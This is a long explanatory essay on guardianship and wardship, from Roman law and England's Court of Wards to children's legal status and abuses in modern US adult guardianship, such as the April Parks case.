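# Guardianship and wardship: protection that removes the legal power to act

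## What guardianship is and what it takes away

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which one person or body, the guardian, has the power to decide for another, the ward. The power may cover the ward's personal decisions (such as where to live and which treatment to accept), the ward's property, or both. Most wards are children. Courts also appoint guardians for adults they find unable to manage their own affairs, and governments have put women, indigenous peoples and whole territories in much the same position. Some writers on artificial intelligence now ask whether humanity could end up in that position too.

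The usual justification for guardianship is that the ward cannot look after their own interests, so somebody else has to. Guardianship takes away the ward's legal power to act, but many wards are neither poor nor locked up. A ward can own a house or inherit a fortune and still lack the power to sign a lease.

### Holding a right and using it

Lawyers explain this position by dividing legal capacity into two parts, as the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does in its *General comment No. 1* (2014). Legal standing is being able to hold rights, for example to own a house or inherit money. Legal agency is being able to use those rights oneself, for example to sell the house, sign a contract, sue or vote. States that restrict disabled people mostly limit their legal agency. The Committee gives the example of a law that lets a person own property but does not respect their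 actions in buying and selling it.

Mental capacity, or competence, is the actual ability to understand and make a decision, as distinct from the legal power to make it. It varies from person to person, and in the same person over time and with the kind of decision. Somebody with advanced dementia may have very little mental capacity but full legal capacity, because nobody has gone to court to have it removed. A ward who has recovered may have mental capacity but still lack legal capacity.

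Under guardianship law, a finding that a person lacks the mental ability to decide removes their legal power to do so. The Committee describes three ways officials make this finding. Some rely on a diagnosis alone, some treat a decision that looks harmful as proof that the person cannot decide, and others test whether the person can understand and weigh the relevant information. The Committee rejects all three and wants supported decision-making instead, in which a person gets help to decide but keeps the legal power to do so.

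### One house and one savings fund

Suppose an American court finds that Ruth, an eighty-year-old with a house and a savings fund, is incapacitated. The judge could make a limited order, which transfers only the decisions she cannot make, according to *What is the definition of guardianship?*, a guide from the elder-law attorneys' association NAELA. Instead, the judge makes a full (or "plenary") order, which removes every right that the law allows a court to remove. State laws differ, so this example uses Nevada's rules on property and Florida's on personal rights.

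Ruth still owns the house and the fund. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (2024), she keeps title to all her property, and FindLaw's *Property title and possession* (2024) gives an equivalent rule from Arkansas. But the guardian takes possession of everything of substantial value, including rents, and may let her keep belongings and money suited to her needs and capacities. If Ruth signs a contract to sell the house, the guardian can cancel it. The guardian can sell the house only with a court's prior approval, after an appraisal, and for a purpose such as paying for her care or investing the proceeds. The guardian pays for her support from the fund and may move it into insured savings accounts or federal bonds without court approval, but needs a court order to make gifts or loans. The guardian also appears for her in lawsuits, unless the judge sees a conflict of interest and appoints somebody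 else for that case.

On personal matters, the Florida Statutes' *Rights of persons determined incapacitated* (2023) divides a ward's rights into three groups. One group, which includes consent to surgery and the choice of a home, can pass to the guardian, although Ruth keeps a right to have her preference about her home honoured so far as it is reasonable. The guardian needs a court's approval for sterilisation, abortion, medical experiments and commitment to an institution.

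The court can take away a second group of rights without giving them to anyone else, which leaves some decisions that nobody can make. If Ruth loses her right to vote, her guardian cannot cast her vote. She can lose the rights to travel, look for work and hold a driving licence in the same way. Her guardian also cannot decide that she will marry, and needs the court's permission even to file for her divorce. If Ruth has lost the right to make contracts, she can marry only with the court's approval.

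The ward keeps the third group of rights whatever the order contains. Ruth can receive visitors, have the need for the guardianship reviewed, and go to court. She also has a right to a lawyer, and the separation of standing from agency does the most damage to this right. In 1992 a Florida appeal court refused to award a lawyer's fees because the ward, having lost the right to contract, "had no power to contract with" the lawyer. Syfert's *Florida Statutes*, an annotated copy of the code, records the ruling beside the section that grants the right to counsel. A ward needs a lawyer to contest every other item on the list, so a right to counsel that she cannot use on her own protects her much less than it appears to.

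Critics of full guardianship often call it "civil death". The phrase comes from older law, under which a man who took a monk's vows counted as dead and his heirs inherited at once. It isn't literally true of Ruth, because her heirs have to wait until she dies and she can still inherit. *Protecting Who from What, and Why, and How?* (Wright, 2004) quotes Claude Pepper, a Florida congressman who campaigned for the elderly: "The typical ward has fewer rights than the typical convicted felon". His comparison is fairly accurate for contracts, marriage and hiring lawyers, since an American prisoner can generally do all three.

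### What the guardian owes

The main protection for someone in Ruth's position is fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in another person's interest rather than one's own. Guardians answer to a judge for how they carry out this duty. In Maryland, the court is formally the guardian and the person it appoints is only its agent, according to Maryland Courts' *The Role of Guardian of the Property*.

A loyal guardian still needs a standard for making decisions, and there are two. Substituted judgment means doing what the ward would have chosen, while best interests means doing what is good for the ward. The Revised Code of Washington's *Duties of guardian for adult* puts substituted judgment first and requires the guardian to work from the ward's past and present wishes, values and actions. The guardian uses best interests instead if they cannot discover what the ward would have wanted, or reasonably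 believe that the ward's choice would do unreasonable harm.

Suppose Ruth always insisted that she would rather die at home than live in a nursing home. Under substituted judgment, she stays at home until her falls become frequent. The guardian may then conclude that her choice endangers her unreasonably, and the second condition allows the guardian to move her. The guardian therefore follows her known wishes while they are fairly safe, but can override them in just the cases where the two are most likely to disagree. The guardian also makes the initial judgment about when her wishes are too dangerous to follow.

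### Rome and the English crown

Roman law already had separate arrangements for the young and for adults. *Tutela* covered children below puberty who had no living father or grandfather in authority over them. Women needed a tutor at any age, on other grounds. *Cura* covered the insane and the spendthrift, who could be sane but lost control of his property because he was wasting what his family had left him. The Twelve Tables, the Roman law code of about 450 BC, gave authority over a madman and his goods to his nearest relatives in the male line. These relatives also stood to inherit from him, so they had more reason to preserve the estate than to spend it on him.

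According to Horstman (1975), in *Protective Services for the Elderly*, English lords of the manor looked after mentally disabled people and their land until a fourteenth-century statute, *De Praerogativa Regis*, gave the king this responsibility. The statute distinguished "idiots", who had lacked understanding from birth, from "lunatics", who had lost it and might recover. The crown had to maintain both out of their own lands. It could keep any surplus from an idiot's estate but had to save a lunatic's for him. A jury of twelve decided on the person's condition. If they found lunacy, the Lord Chancellor placed the lunatic in a friend's care, with an allowance, and usually appointed the heir to manage the estate. The heir did not get custody of the lunatic, "to prevent sinister practices", as the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone put it.

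Modern law keeps that division. The National Center for State Courts' *Guardianship Definitions and Types* distinguishes a guardian of the person from a guardian of the estate, and one individual may be both. Some US states call guardianship of property a conservatorship, and California uses that word for guardianship of adults in general.

The king's power over people who could not care for themselves became known as *parens patriae*, "parent of the country", and the American states took it over after independence. Horstman contrasts it with the police power, under which a state may confine dangerous people to protect everyone else. A person facing the police power gets strict procedural safeguards, because the state is plainly an opponent. A state acting as parent claims to want only what is best for the individual, so judges did not treat it as an opponent and relaxed the procedure. Ruth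 would lose much the same liberty under either power, but the relaxed procedure would leave her less able to dispute the loss.

### Wardship for profit

Medieval England also had a form of guardianship whose first purpose was not the ward's welfare. After the Norman Conquest, landholders held many estates in return for military service, a tenure called knight-service. A child could not fight, so when a tenant died and left an heir under age, the lord took the income of the land, took custody of the child and chose whom the child would marry (Bottomley, 2023, *Institutional Change and Property Rights before the Industrial Revolution*). According to a seventeenth-century treatise transcribed by Linguistic DNA, boys remained wards until twenty-one, and girls became wards only if they were under fourteen and unmarried when the ancestor died.

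Wardship lost its military purpose once kings hired their armies for cash. Henry VII revived it to raise money, and from 1540 a Court of Wards administered it under Henry VIII and his successors. The court almost always sold the wardship, usually to a courtier. Bottomley estimates that one in nine successions among landed families led to wardship in the generation before the court existed, and about one in four in the court's last thirty years of peacetime business.

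Part of that rise came from pressure on juries. When a landholder died, a local jury determined how he had held his land, and land held for a money rent ("socage") did not expose the heir to wardship. After Henry Kitchin died in 1638, the jury twice found that he had held his land in socage. The court summoned jurors to London, a round trip of at least thirty days, and finally obtained a verdict of knight-service by ordering one "without hearing of any evidence at all to the contrary".

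The profits from wardships were large, but the crown received little of them. A private note of eleven payments for wardships, made while Elizabeth I's minister Lord Burghley was Master of the Court, adds up to over £3,100, while the court's books record £906 for the same sales. Bottomley infers that the £3,100 went to Burghley, and the note ends with an instruction to burn it. Buyers also resold wardships. Charles Bussy bought the wardship of Dorothy Dethicke and her estate in 1595 for about £53, and John Harpur later acquired it for about £867. Harpur married her to his youngest son, which secured her land for his family.

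The heir's title was usually safe during the wardship because guardians could not normally sell the land. Instead they stripped it, felling the woods, exhausting the soil and letting the houses fall down. A ward with a grievance had to take it to the Court of Wards, which had sold the wardship in the first place. In 1600 one ward won a case against his stepfather over timber worth £2,500 but received £13 in damages. Bottomley looked at fourteen orders against damage to wards' estates from the first half of 1636 and found none that appeared to be aimed at a guardian.

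Land prices give a rough measure of what a family lost while it kept its title. In crown sales of rural land under Mary I, socage land sold for an average of 26 times its yearly income and knight-service land for 23.9 times. The comparison is imperfect because the crown reserved knight-service for the larger parcels, but a dispute from the 1630s also suggests that knight-service lowered the value of land. A buyer had paid for socage land, but some of it turned out to be held by knight-service, and the Mayor of Bath, as arbitrator, put the difference at two and a half years' income.

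Not all historians see the court as simply predatory. Strange (2023), in *‘The contempt and reproach of our nation’?*, studied its records for 1617 to 1624 and describes people of varied means using it to seek redress. That is a useful correction, though royal wardship had caused the troubles they brought there. The court also improved in one respect. The share of wardships it sold to the ward's family or kin rose from 20% around 1550 to 70% in 1640–41, partly because families would pay more.

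Landowners in Parliament ended crown wardship. They were the fathers of future wards, and some had been wards themselves. Distant Reader's *An Act for the taking away the Court of Wards and Liveries* dates the removal to 24 February 1645 (1646 in the modern calendar), during the Civil War. When the monarchy returned, the *Tenures Abolition Act 1660* confirmed it, on the ground that the system had burdened the kingdom more than it had benefited the king. The king still wanted compensation. British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 8* records a resolution of May 1660 to give him £100,000 a year, charged on all lands. By November, as British History Online shows, members were debating whether to take the money from half the excise on beer, ale, cider and spirits. The crown did eventually get an excise, so drinkers of every class paid to free the heirs of landed families.

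### Mill's rule and its two exceptions

Feudal wardship is easy to criticize because the guardian plainly gained from it. Paternalism, overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, is harder to argue against. John Stuart Mill made the classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". He argued, largely on practical grounds, that people care more and know more about their own lives than anyone else does, so outsiders who interfere in someone's private conduct will probably interfere wrongly.

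Mill then made two exceptions, for children and for "backward" societies, where he thought a whole people might count as being in its "nonage", the legal term for being under age. He considered despotism legitimate there if it aimed at the people's improvement and achieved it. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, so he had a professional interest in this conclusion.

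The analogy between a child and a people has an important weakness. The law fixes in advance the date when a child comes of age, and no guardian can postpone it. No date is fixed for a people, so someone has to judge whether it has improved enough. In practice that is the ruler, who may have a good deal to lose by saying yes. Mill's second exception also requires no finding about the individual, so the most capable person in a "backward" society is a ward along with everyone else. This is group wardship, or guardianship imposed on people because they belong to a class.

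Four questions therefore apply to any guardianship, whether over one person or a nation: who decided that the ward was incapable, who gained from the arrangement, who could hear a complaint, and how it could end. An heir in the Court of Wards fared badly on the second and third questions, and also on the first if the jury had been to London. A boy's wardship did at least have a definite end, at age twenty-one.

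## Children: the wardship almost everyone accepts

Nearly every child becomes a ward at birth, without a hearing, and in most countries stops being one at eighteen. Wardship applies to children as a group, whatever their ability, so a gifted seventeen-year-old is as much a ward as a toddler. Few people object to the arrangement itself, but people disagree about how much legal power it should remove and how early it should end.

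### What a minor can and cannot do

Suppose Ruth dies and leaves her house to her grandson Daniel, who is fourteen. Daniel owns it at once but cannot manage it. In most American states his parents have no automatic right to manage it either, because custody does not include control of the child's property. If the property is substantial, a court appoints a guardian of the estate, unless Ruth's will put a trustee in charge. The guardian or trustee looks after the house and its income until Daniel comes of age.

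Daniel can make contracts, but most of them are voidable, which means he can cancel them and the other party cannot. If he buys a motorbike on credit, he can keep to the deal or hand the bike back. The main exception is for necessaries, such as food and lodging, for which he owes a reasonable price. He is better off in this respect than Ruth was, since her guardian decided whether to cancel her contracts. But few sellers will give credit to a customer who can back out.

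Daniel cannot vote, and his parents decide where he lives, which school he attends and, ordinarily, whether he has an operation. If a careless driver injures him, the claim for damages is his, but an adult has to bring it for him.

Criminal law traditionally held children responsible much sooner than they could make a binding sale. At common law, a child under seven could not form a criminal intent, but an older child faced arrest, trial and, in theory, the same punishment as an adult, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *In re Gault* (1967). In theory, that punishment could include hanging, even for an eight-year-old.

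### Confinement without a trial

American reformers set out to spare children adult punishment. In doing so they also removed the defences that an adult would have had.

In the 1830s a justice of the peace sent a girl named Mary Ann Crouse to the Philadelphia House of Refuge after her mother testified that she could not control her daughter's "vicious conduct". Her father asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to release her, arguing that the state could not hold her without a jury trial. The judges unanimously refused in *Ex parte Crouse* (1839), reprinted in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*. They called the House "not a prison, but a school" and compared her confinement to the restraint placed on every schoolchild. They held that parents keep control of their children only while the public allows it, and that the state as *parens patriae* may replace parents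 who are "incompetent or corrupt".

The judges reasoned that Mary Ann needed no trial because the House would do her good. But her parents disagreed about whether she needed reforming, and a trial would have been a way to find out.

Illinois set up a juvenile court in 1899 and every other state followed. Supporters of these courts held that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody". They reasoned that the state could provide custody when parents failed to, and that this took nothing from the child, who had no right to liberty. The hearings counted as civil, so the safeguards of a criminal trial did not apply.

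Gerald Gault's case shows how far this could go. In June 1964 an Arizona sheriff took Gerald, who was fifteen, into custody after a neighbour complained of a lewd telephone call. His parents were at work and nobody told them. At the first hearing, the next day, no witness took an oath and nobody kept a record. The neighbour attended neither this hearing nor the second. Gerald's mother asked for her to come and say which of two boys had done the talking, but the judge said the neighbour did not have to be there. He committed Gerald to the State Industrial School for up to six years, until the age of twenty-one. An adult would have faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail. Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases. When a lawyer later questioned the judge about his reasons, the judge mentioned an allegation that Gerald had stolen a baseball glove, though no court had ever held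 a hearing on it.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1967. Justice Fortas wrote that "the condition of being a boy does not justify a kangaroo court" (quoted in NCJRS, 1996). A child facing confinement now had the right to receive written notice of the charge, have a lawyer, remain silent and cross-examine witnesses. The justices did not decide whether the child also had a right to appeal. In 1970 they required proof beyond reasonable doubt in juvenile cases, but in 1971 they declined to require juries.

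According to figures in the opinion, judges in New York, where most children already had lawyers, dismissed 2,242 of 10,755 boys' cases (21%) and 306 of 1,051 girls' cases (29%) for lack of proof in 1965–66. Where children had no lawyers, courts probably confined some whose cases would have been dismissed in New York.

Later research suggests that children need these protections more than adults do. Grisso (2003), working with Steinberg, Woolard and colleagues, compared 927 adolescents with 466 young adults, some in detention and some not, on the abilities a defendant needs at trial. Those aged fifteen and under did worse, and more of them were as impaired as adults whom courts find unfit to stand trial. They were also more inclined to do what an authority seemed to want, yet the informal hearing relied on a child talking frankly to a fatherly judge. The MacArthur Foundation reports that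 about half of the 11- to 13-year-olds recommended that an imaginary suspect confess, compared with a fifth of the 18- to 24-year-olds.

### When parents decide

In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court reviewed a Georgia law that let parents place a child in a state mental hospital if the staff agreed. The justices accepted that the child had a constitutional interest in staying free, but they presumed that parents act in their child's best interests. They therefore required a neutral person to check the admission and review it from time to time, but that person could be a hospital doctor, and no lawyer or formal hearing was needed. Fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault, who had a right to a lawyer when the state wanted to send him to an industrial school, would have had no such right under *Parham* if his parents had wanted to send him to a psychiatric ward.

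Parents also decide about their children's ordinary medical care, but *Teen Health Care Decisions* (Harris, 2017) describes exceptions. Every American state lets minors consent to treatment for sexually transmitted infections, and 47 let them consent to outpatient drug treatment. Legislators passed these laws because many teenagers would go untreated rather than tell their parents, not because they thought teenagers especially competent in these matters. Only 14 states have a "mature minor" rule, which lets a doctor or court find that a particular child is able to decide. Three more allow minors in general to consent in at least some circumstances.

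In American law, proof that a child is competent does not usually end the parents' authority. Weithorn (2020) argues in *When Does A Minor’s Legal Competence To Make Health Care Decisions Matter?* that competence becomes relevant only after a legislature or court has decided, for some other reason, that parental control is working badly in a particular area of care. One of Harris's examples is a fifteen-year-old whose second transplanted liver is failing and who wants to stop a drug that leaves him in too much pain to walk. However well he understands his situation, the traditional rule gives the decision to his mother, who is unsure what is best.

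English judges went further in *Gillick* (1985). Victoria Gillick, a mother of five girls, challenged government guidance that allowed doctors, in some cases, to prescribe contraception to girls under sixteen without their parents' consent. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her by three to two. Lord Scarman held that the parents' right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up their own mind. Under his test, whether a child can decide depends on that child's ability to understand the particular decision, rather than on a rule for all children.

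The finding of competence is more useful to a child who accepts treatment than to one who refuses it. In 1992 the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat a sixteen-year-old girl with anorexia against her will, and held that a court could override even a competent minor's refusal. A minor whose competence is doubted can also lose the decision. Harris describes a similar tendency with adults, whose competence doctors seldom question when they accept medical advice.

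Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) gives children who can form their own views the right to express them in all matters affecting them, and to have those views given due weight according to the child's age and maturity. It entitles children to be heard, but adults still decide. The right also depends on a test of mental ability, of a kind that the UN's disability committee rejects for adults.

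### When ability matures

Harris notes that in 1979 the justices made confident statements about young people's poor judgment without much support. Psychologists then looked for evidence. The best-known early study, Weithorn and Campbell's *The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (1982), gave hypothetical medical choices to 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 and scored them against four legal standards of competence. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults, according to *A Clinical Study of Competency to Consent to Treatment in Pediatrics* (Billick, Burgert and colleagues, 2001). The 9-year-olds understood and reasoned about the treatments less well, but their preferences were just as reasonable. The study had so few people at each age that it could have missed a modest difference, and choosing for an imaginary patient is easier than choosing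 while ill and frightened.

Billick and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 69 outpatients aged 5 to 18, and 67 passed. The high pass rate reflects the test as much as the children, because the pass mark came from earlier work with psychiatric patients and some questions were as simple as why the child had come to see the doctor. Billick and colleagues suggested that children might need different norms. They also describe a study by Alderson of 120 children having orthopaedic surgery, in which children, parents and health professionals each gave an age at which a child could decide. The children said 14 on average, their parents 13.9 and the professionals 10.3. *Informed consent instead of assent is appropriate in children* puts general competence at about 11 for research, rather than treatment.

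All these studies concern fairly calm decisions. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues measured calm reasoning and self-control separately in more than 5,200 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, including China, Kenya, Jordan, Sweden and the United States. They measured reasoning capacity with memory and word-fluency tasks. They measured self-control with a questionnaire about resisting friends' influence, choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, a gambling game, and a puzzle that recorded how long people paused before their first move.

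Reasoning capacity rose steeply until about 16 and then levelled off in every country except Jordan. Self-control kept improving past 18 in the overall sample, but its pattern varied far more between countries than that of reasoning capacity. It had no significant relationship with age in Jordan and Kenya, and it declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia. Across the whole sample, the age trend accounted for only about 9% of the variation in self-control, so age is a poor guide to a particular person's self-control. The researchers recruited in cities and compared different people at each age, so some of the differences may come from when and where people grew up.

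Icenogle and colleagues propose two legal ages, perhaps 16 for decisions made without pressure and 18 or later for those made in the heat of the moment. This fits the evidence better than a single age, but it would still misclassify many people because ability grows by degrees. The philosopher Francis Schrag used this difficulty to raise a question about adults as well.

### Votes at 16

Voting is among the least hurried legal decisions, so the two-age proposal would seem to set the voting age at 16. Austria adopted that age in 2007, and Scotland and Wales use it for their own parliaments. The British government's Representation of the People Bill would extend it to UK-wide elections, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026). MPs voted on the bill's third reading in September 2026, according to Stephen Morgan MP's *Portsmouth’s 16- & 17-year-olds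 a step closer to voting* (2026), and it then went to the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes proposals in the Lords to keep the age at 18, to set it at 17 and to hold a referendum.

The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) reports that people in Austria, Scotland and Germany who could first vote at 16 or 17 were more likely to vote in their twenties than those who could first vote at 18. The Society campaigns for votes at 16, but its explanation is plausible: most 16-year-olds still live at home and go to school, where somebody can help them vote for the first time. However, this evidence is about turnout, while opponents mostly doubt young people's judgment. The Society also reports that two-thirds of Scottish adults opposed the lower voting age before it was introduced and that support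 later reached 60%, so familiarity may do more than research to settle the argument.

The vote differs from the other rights a minor lacks, because voters can change the rules of the wardship. The bill would give that power only to some of the oldest minors. It excludes young people in youth detention, though minors in state custody have the most to say about how the state treats its wards. One peer has tabled an amendment to find out whether the exclusion also covers secure children's homes.

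### Why people accept it

One reason people accept wardship for children is that it ends on a fixed date, so parents gain little by keeping a child incapable and have good reason to prepare the child for independence. But Gerald Gault's commitment also had a fixed end. An end date limits how long a bad guardianship lasts, but it doesn't protect the child in the meantime. Children who are mistreated also may not complain once they are free to do so. Survivors who spoke to Australia's royal commission on child sexual abuse in institutions, which reported in 2017, had taken about 24 years on average to tell anyone.

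Another reason is that adults who make rules for children once lived under similar rules and can remember which ones were unbearable. This helps protect children in ordinary families, but it is a much weaker safeguard for those in institutions. There is no reason to think the judge who committed Gerald had ever been in an industrial school. Most legislators have not been in one either, and do not expect their own children to go. The landowners who abolished the Court of Wards were protecting their own heirs, whereas the families of institutionalised children have tended to be poor and have little influence.

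The strongest reason for making parents the guardians is probably affection. CBHD's *Paradigms of Decision-Making with the Maturing Child or Adolescent* cites the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that most parents care deeply about their children, know their needs better than others do, and have to live with the results of their choices. Some parents are cruel or neglectful, and since 1889 British authorities have had a statutory power to remove a child from abusive parents. But a removed child needs another guardian, and Buchanan and Brock's points all apply less strongly to an institution. Authorities can also remove children from parents who love them, as Australian governments did with many Aboriginal families.

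Ireland's industrial schools show what can happen without affection or effective supervision. Courts sent children there, often because their families were poor, and Catholic religious orders ran the schools. The state paid the orders a grant for each child, so an order lost income whenever a child went home. In 2009 a government commission under the judge Seán Ryan found that harsh and arbitrary beatings were pervasive and that sexual abuse was endemic in the boys' institutions. The Department of Education was supposed to inspect the schools and deal with complaints, but deferred to the orders.

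J.R., the boy named in *Parham*, had no parent to decide for him. Officials had taken him from his parents as a baby because of neglect, and he had lived in seven foster homes before the state put him in a mental hospital at age seven. The majority still held that the state could admit its own wards by much the same procedure as parents could use for their children, since nothing showed that its officials cared less about a child's welfare than a parent would. Justice Brennan, dissenting with two colleagues, would have required a hearing before wards like J.R. were admitted. He accepted that such a hearing could set a child against parents who would later have to take the child home, but thought a social worker's relationship with a ward needed no such protection.

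## Adult guardianship in the United States

When a person turns eighteen, American law stops presuming that they need someone else to run their life and starts presuming that they can do it themselves. Anyone who thinks a particular adult can't has to persuade a judge. Ruth became a ward in this way, and her case would have gone through much the same stages anywhere in the country.

### From petition to order

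Suppose Ruth's son Martin finds a drawer full of unpaid bills and files a petition for guardianship. The petition describes her condition, explains why she needs a guardian and proposes one, probably Martin himself. The court must then notify Ruth and her close relatives. In Virginia the notice must be in at least 14-point type, with a warning in bold capitals about the rights she could lose. In Florida a court-appointed lawyer must visit her within 24 hours and read her the petition. These examples come from *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), a report by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency that advises the President and Congress. The report draws on a review of earlier research and on interviews with 46 people who had experience of guardianship. The Council acknowledges that this is too few for statistics, but the interviews are useful for understanding how the system works in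 practice.

Most states provide a lawyer for someone in Ruth's position, but the lawyer's role varies by state. In some, the lawyer argues for what Ruth wants. In others, the lawyer tells the judge what would be best for her, which may be the guardianship she is trying to avoid. In that case, there may be nobody in court arguing for what she wants.

The judge has to find that Ruth has a disabling condition and that it leaves her unable to manage her personal or financial affairs. The evidence usually comes from a doctor, who can diagnose dementia but may know little about how she copes at home. Most states require "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the ordinary civil one. New Hampshire requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial.

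Guardianship hearings are often over in minutes, and a Utah court committee compared the procedure to "processing a traffic ticket". *A Potential Civil Death* (Sell, 2019) cites a 1991 study in which only 10% of people facing guardianship attended their own hearing. According to the National Council on Disability, a 1994 study of ten states found that about a third of them had a lawyer at the hearing. Judges in that study granted 94% of the petitions and limited the guardian's powers in only 13% of the orders.

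These figures are old, and the high success rate proves little by itself, because families seldom go to court over a relative who is managing well. The shortage of limited orders is harder to defend, since few people lose every ability at once and many states prefer limited guardianship by law. But a full order is easier to draft and spares the court another hearing each time the ward declines. Tom Berry, a former probate judge in Maine, told a Senate committee that he granted no full guardianships in at least his last five years on the bench, and that families were often glad he hadn't.

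Many new wards are young adults. Texas officials reviewed 165 guardianship cases filed in 2013, mostly outside the big cities, and found that 51% involved someone just turning eighteen. Parents of children with intellectual disabilities often petition at that point because their legal authority is about to end. For these young people, guardianship continues the wardship of childhood, with no set end date. In a survey of 1,225 people, most of them parents of someone with a disability, school staff were the most common source of the suggestion to seek guardianship.

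### April Parks

An emergency order gives a guardian control before the full hearing. There is good reason to allow this when a person is losing their savings or needs an urgent operation. But the judge hears only one side, and the ward may already be living somewhere else by the time they can reply.

In 2013 April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada, arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a couple in their sixties whom she did not know, with a court order making her their guardian. Neither the Norths nor their adult daughter had received notice. Rachel Aviv, who told their story in *The New Yorker* in 2017, reported that Parks had filed an emergency petition supported by short letters from medical staff, and that neither of the Norths had a diagnosis of dementia. Parks moved them into a care facility, and their daughter found them gone when she came to visit. Parks also sold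 their belongings.

Parks had hundreds of wards over the years and charged their estates for her time. In March 2017 a grand jury indicted her and three associates on more than 200 felony counts. The charges concerned over 150 people, according to the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018). Prosecutors alleged, among other things, that she had billed wards for unnecessary work and charged several of them for the same hours. She pleaded guilty to exploitation, theft and perjury, and in January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison.

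Parks needed and obtained a judge's signature for each appointment. Complaints about her went to the court that had appointed her, much as an heir with a grievance had to go back to the Court of Wards. The Norths' daughter had many grounds for complaint and pursued them energetically, but it still took years, a change in public attention and a criminal investigation to stop Parks.

### Fees and accounts

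A guardian is usually entitled to a "reasonable fee" from the ward's estate. Setting up a guardianship commonly costs between $1,500 and $5,000, and more if anybody contests it. In 2013 Florida's guardianship association asked its 400 professional members what they charged, and 130 replied. Their rates ran from $15 to $125 an hour, most often between $45 and $85. At $85 an hour, five hours' work a month would cost Ruth $5,100 a year. Ruth also pays for any lawyer the guardian hires.

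Several of the Florida guardians said that their hourly rate depended on how many poor wards they looked after for free. The association rightly considers this unfair to the wards who pay, though the underlying problem is that states do not fund enough public guardians. Martin could charge for paying Ruth's bills, but generally not for the ordinary things a son does for his mother.

Courts check guardians' spending mainly through paperwork. The guardian of an estate normally files an inventory soon after appointment and then an account every year, but many courts have nobody to read them. Texas provided $250,000 for a team of three to review the files. By April 2018 the team had gone through more than 27,000 cases and found that 43% did not meet the reporting requirements. Most of the guardians at fault were relatives or friends. Many had probably just failed to file a form rather than stolen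 anything, but the reviewers also regularly found unauthorised withdrawals and gifts.

The Texas figures appear in a report that the Senate Special Committee on Aging published after a year-long inquiry, which included a public hearing and more than 100 written responses from courts, agencies and advocates. The Committee concluded that courts monitor guardians too little and rarely restore rights, and that few states have usable data. It recommended criminal background checks for all prospective guardians, which many courts did not require.

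The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, showed that unsuitable people could easily pass the existing checks on professional guardians. For GAO's *Guardianships* (2010), investigators invented two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number, and applied for certification in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. Both applicants met the requirements in all four states.

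The same GAO investigators examined 20 closed cases in which a court or agency had found a guardian guilty or liable. The guardians had improperly taken $5.4 million from 158 people. A former taxi driver in Missouri embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer and exotic dancers. County workers found the man in the guardian's filthy basement, wearing a nappy and an old shirt. In 6 of the 20 cases the court had not screened the guardian adequately, and in 12 it had failed to supervise the guardian. GAO chose cases where something had gone badly wrong, so they illustrate how abuse gets past a court but can't be used to estimate how often it does. GAO also collected hundreds of allegations of abuse from 45 states and Washington, DC, but could not determine whether abuse was widespread.

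### Getting rights back

Suppose Ruth's confusion came from a mixture of medicines and clears up when her doctor changes them. Every state lets her ask the court to restore her rights. In 20 states a handwritten note or a spoken request is enough to start the process, though some practitioners say courts can ignore such requests.

A ward who has lost the power to contract may also be unable to hire a lawyer, as the Florida fee case showed. Twelve states require the court to appoint one when a ward seeks restoration. This is often the lawyer who represented her at the original hearing, who may privately decide that she still needs a guardian.

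Ruth's guardian can usually oppose the request and charge the legal costs to her estate, so she may be paying the lawyers on both sides. An attorney from a federally funded disability service told the National Council on Disability that she had represented clients for free while their estates paid the guardian and the guardian's lawyer to oppose them. In one case, the judge kept the ward's earlier lawyer on as co-counsel, and that lawyer then testified that his client still needed a guardian. The court eventually restored all the ward's rights, but by then the estate had paid him.

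There is an argument for letting guardians spend a ward's money to oppose the ward's petition to end the guardianship. A guardian may honestly believe that a swindler is behind the petition, and few guardians would oppose it if they had to pay personally. But a professional guardian loses income when a guardianship ends, so the ward may be paying to protect the guardian's fees. After a Colorado appeal court allowed the practice, the state's legislature barred guardians from opposing a ward's own petition. The practice remains possible in other states.

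The burden of proof can also work against her. Eight states require the person seeking restoration to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. Martin had to meet the same standard to take Ruth's rights away, so when the evidence is close, a person keeps the status she already has, whether free or a ward. Thirty-four jurisdictions have no standard for restoration in their statutes. Seventeen states require or allow courts to block new petitions for up to a year, which protects estates from repeated hopeless claims but also delays good ones.

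In 2017 the American Bar Association and Virginia Tech published a study of the restoration of wards' rights. Only four states could supply court files, which covered 275 successful cases. The typical person whose rights were restored was about 40, lived at home, had a mental illness and owned less than $50,000. Very few had dementia, which seldom improves, so the rarity of restoration does not by itself mean that most wards are wrongly held. In North Carolina, about three-quarters of the 223 petitions decided between 2010 and 2015 succeeded. People who reach a judge seem to have a fair chance, but many wards probably never learn that they can petition.

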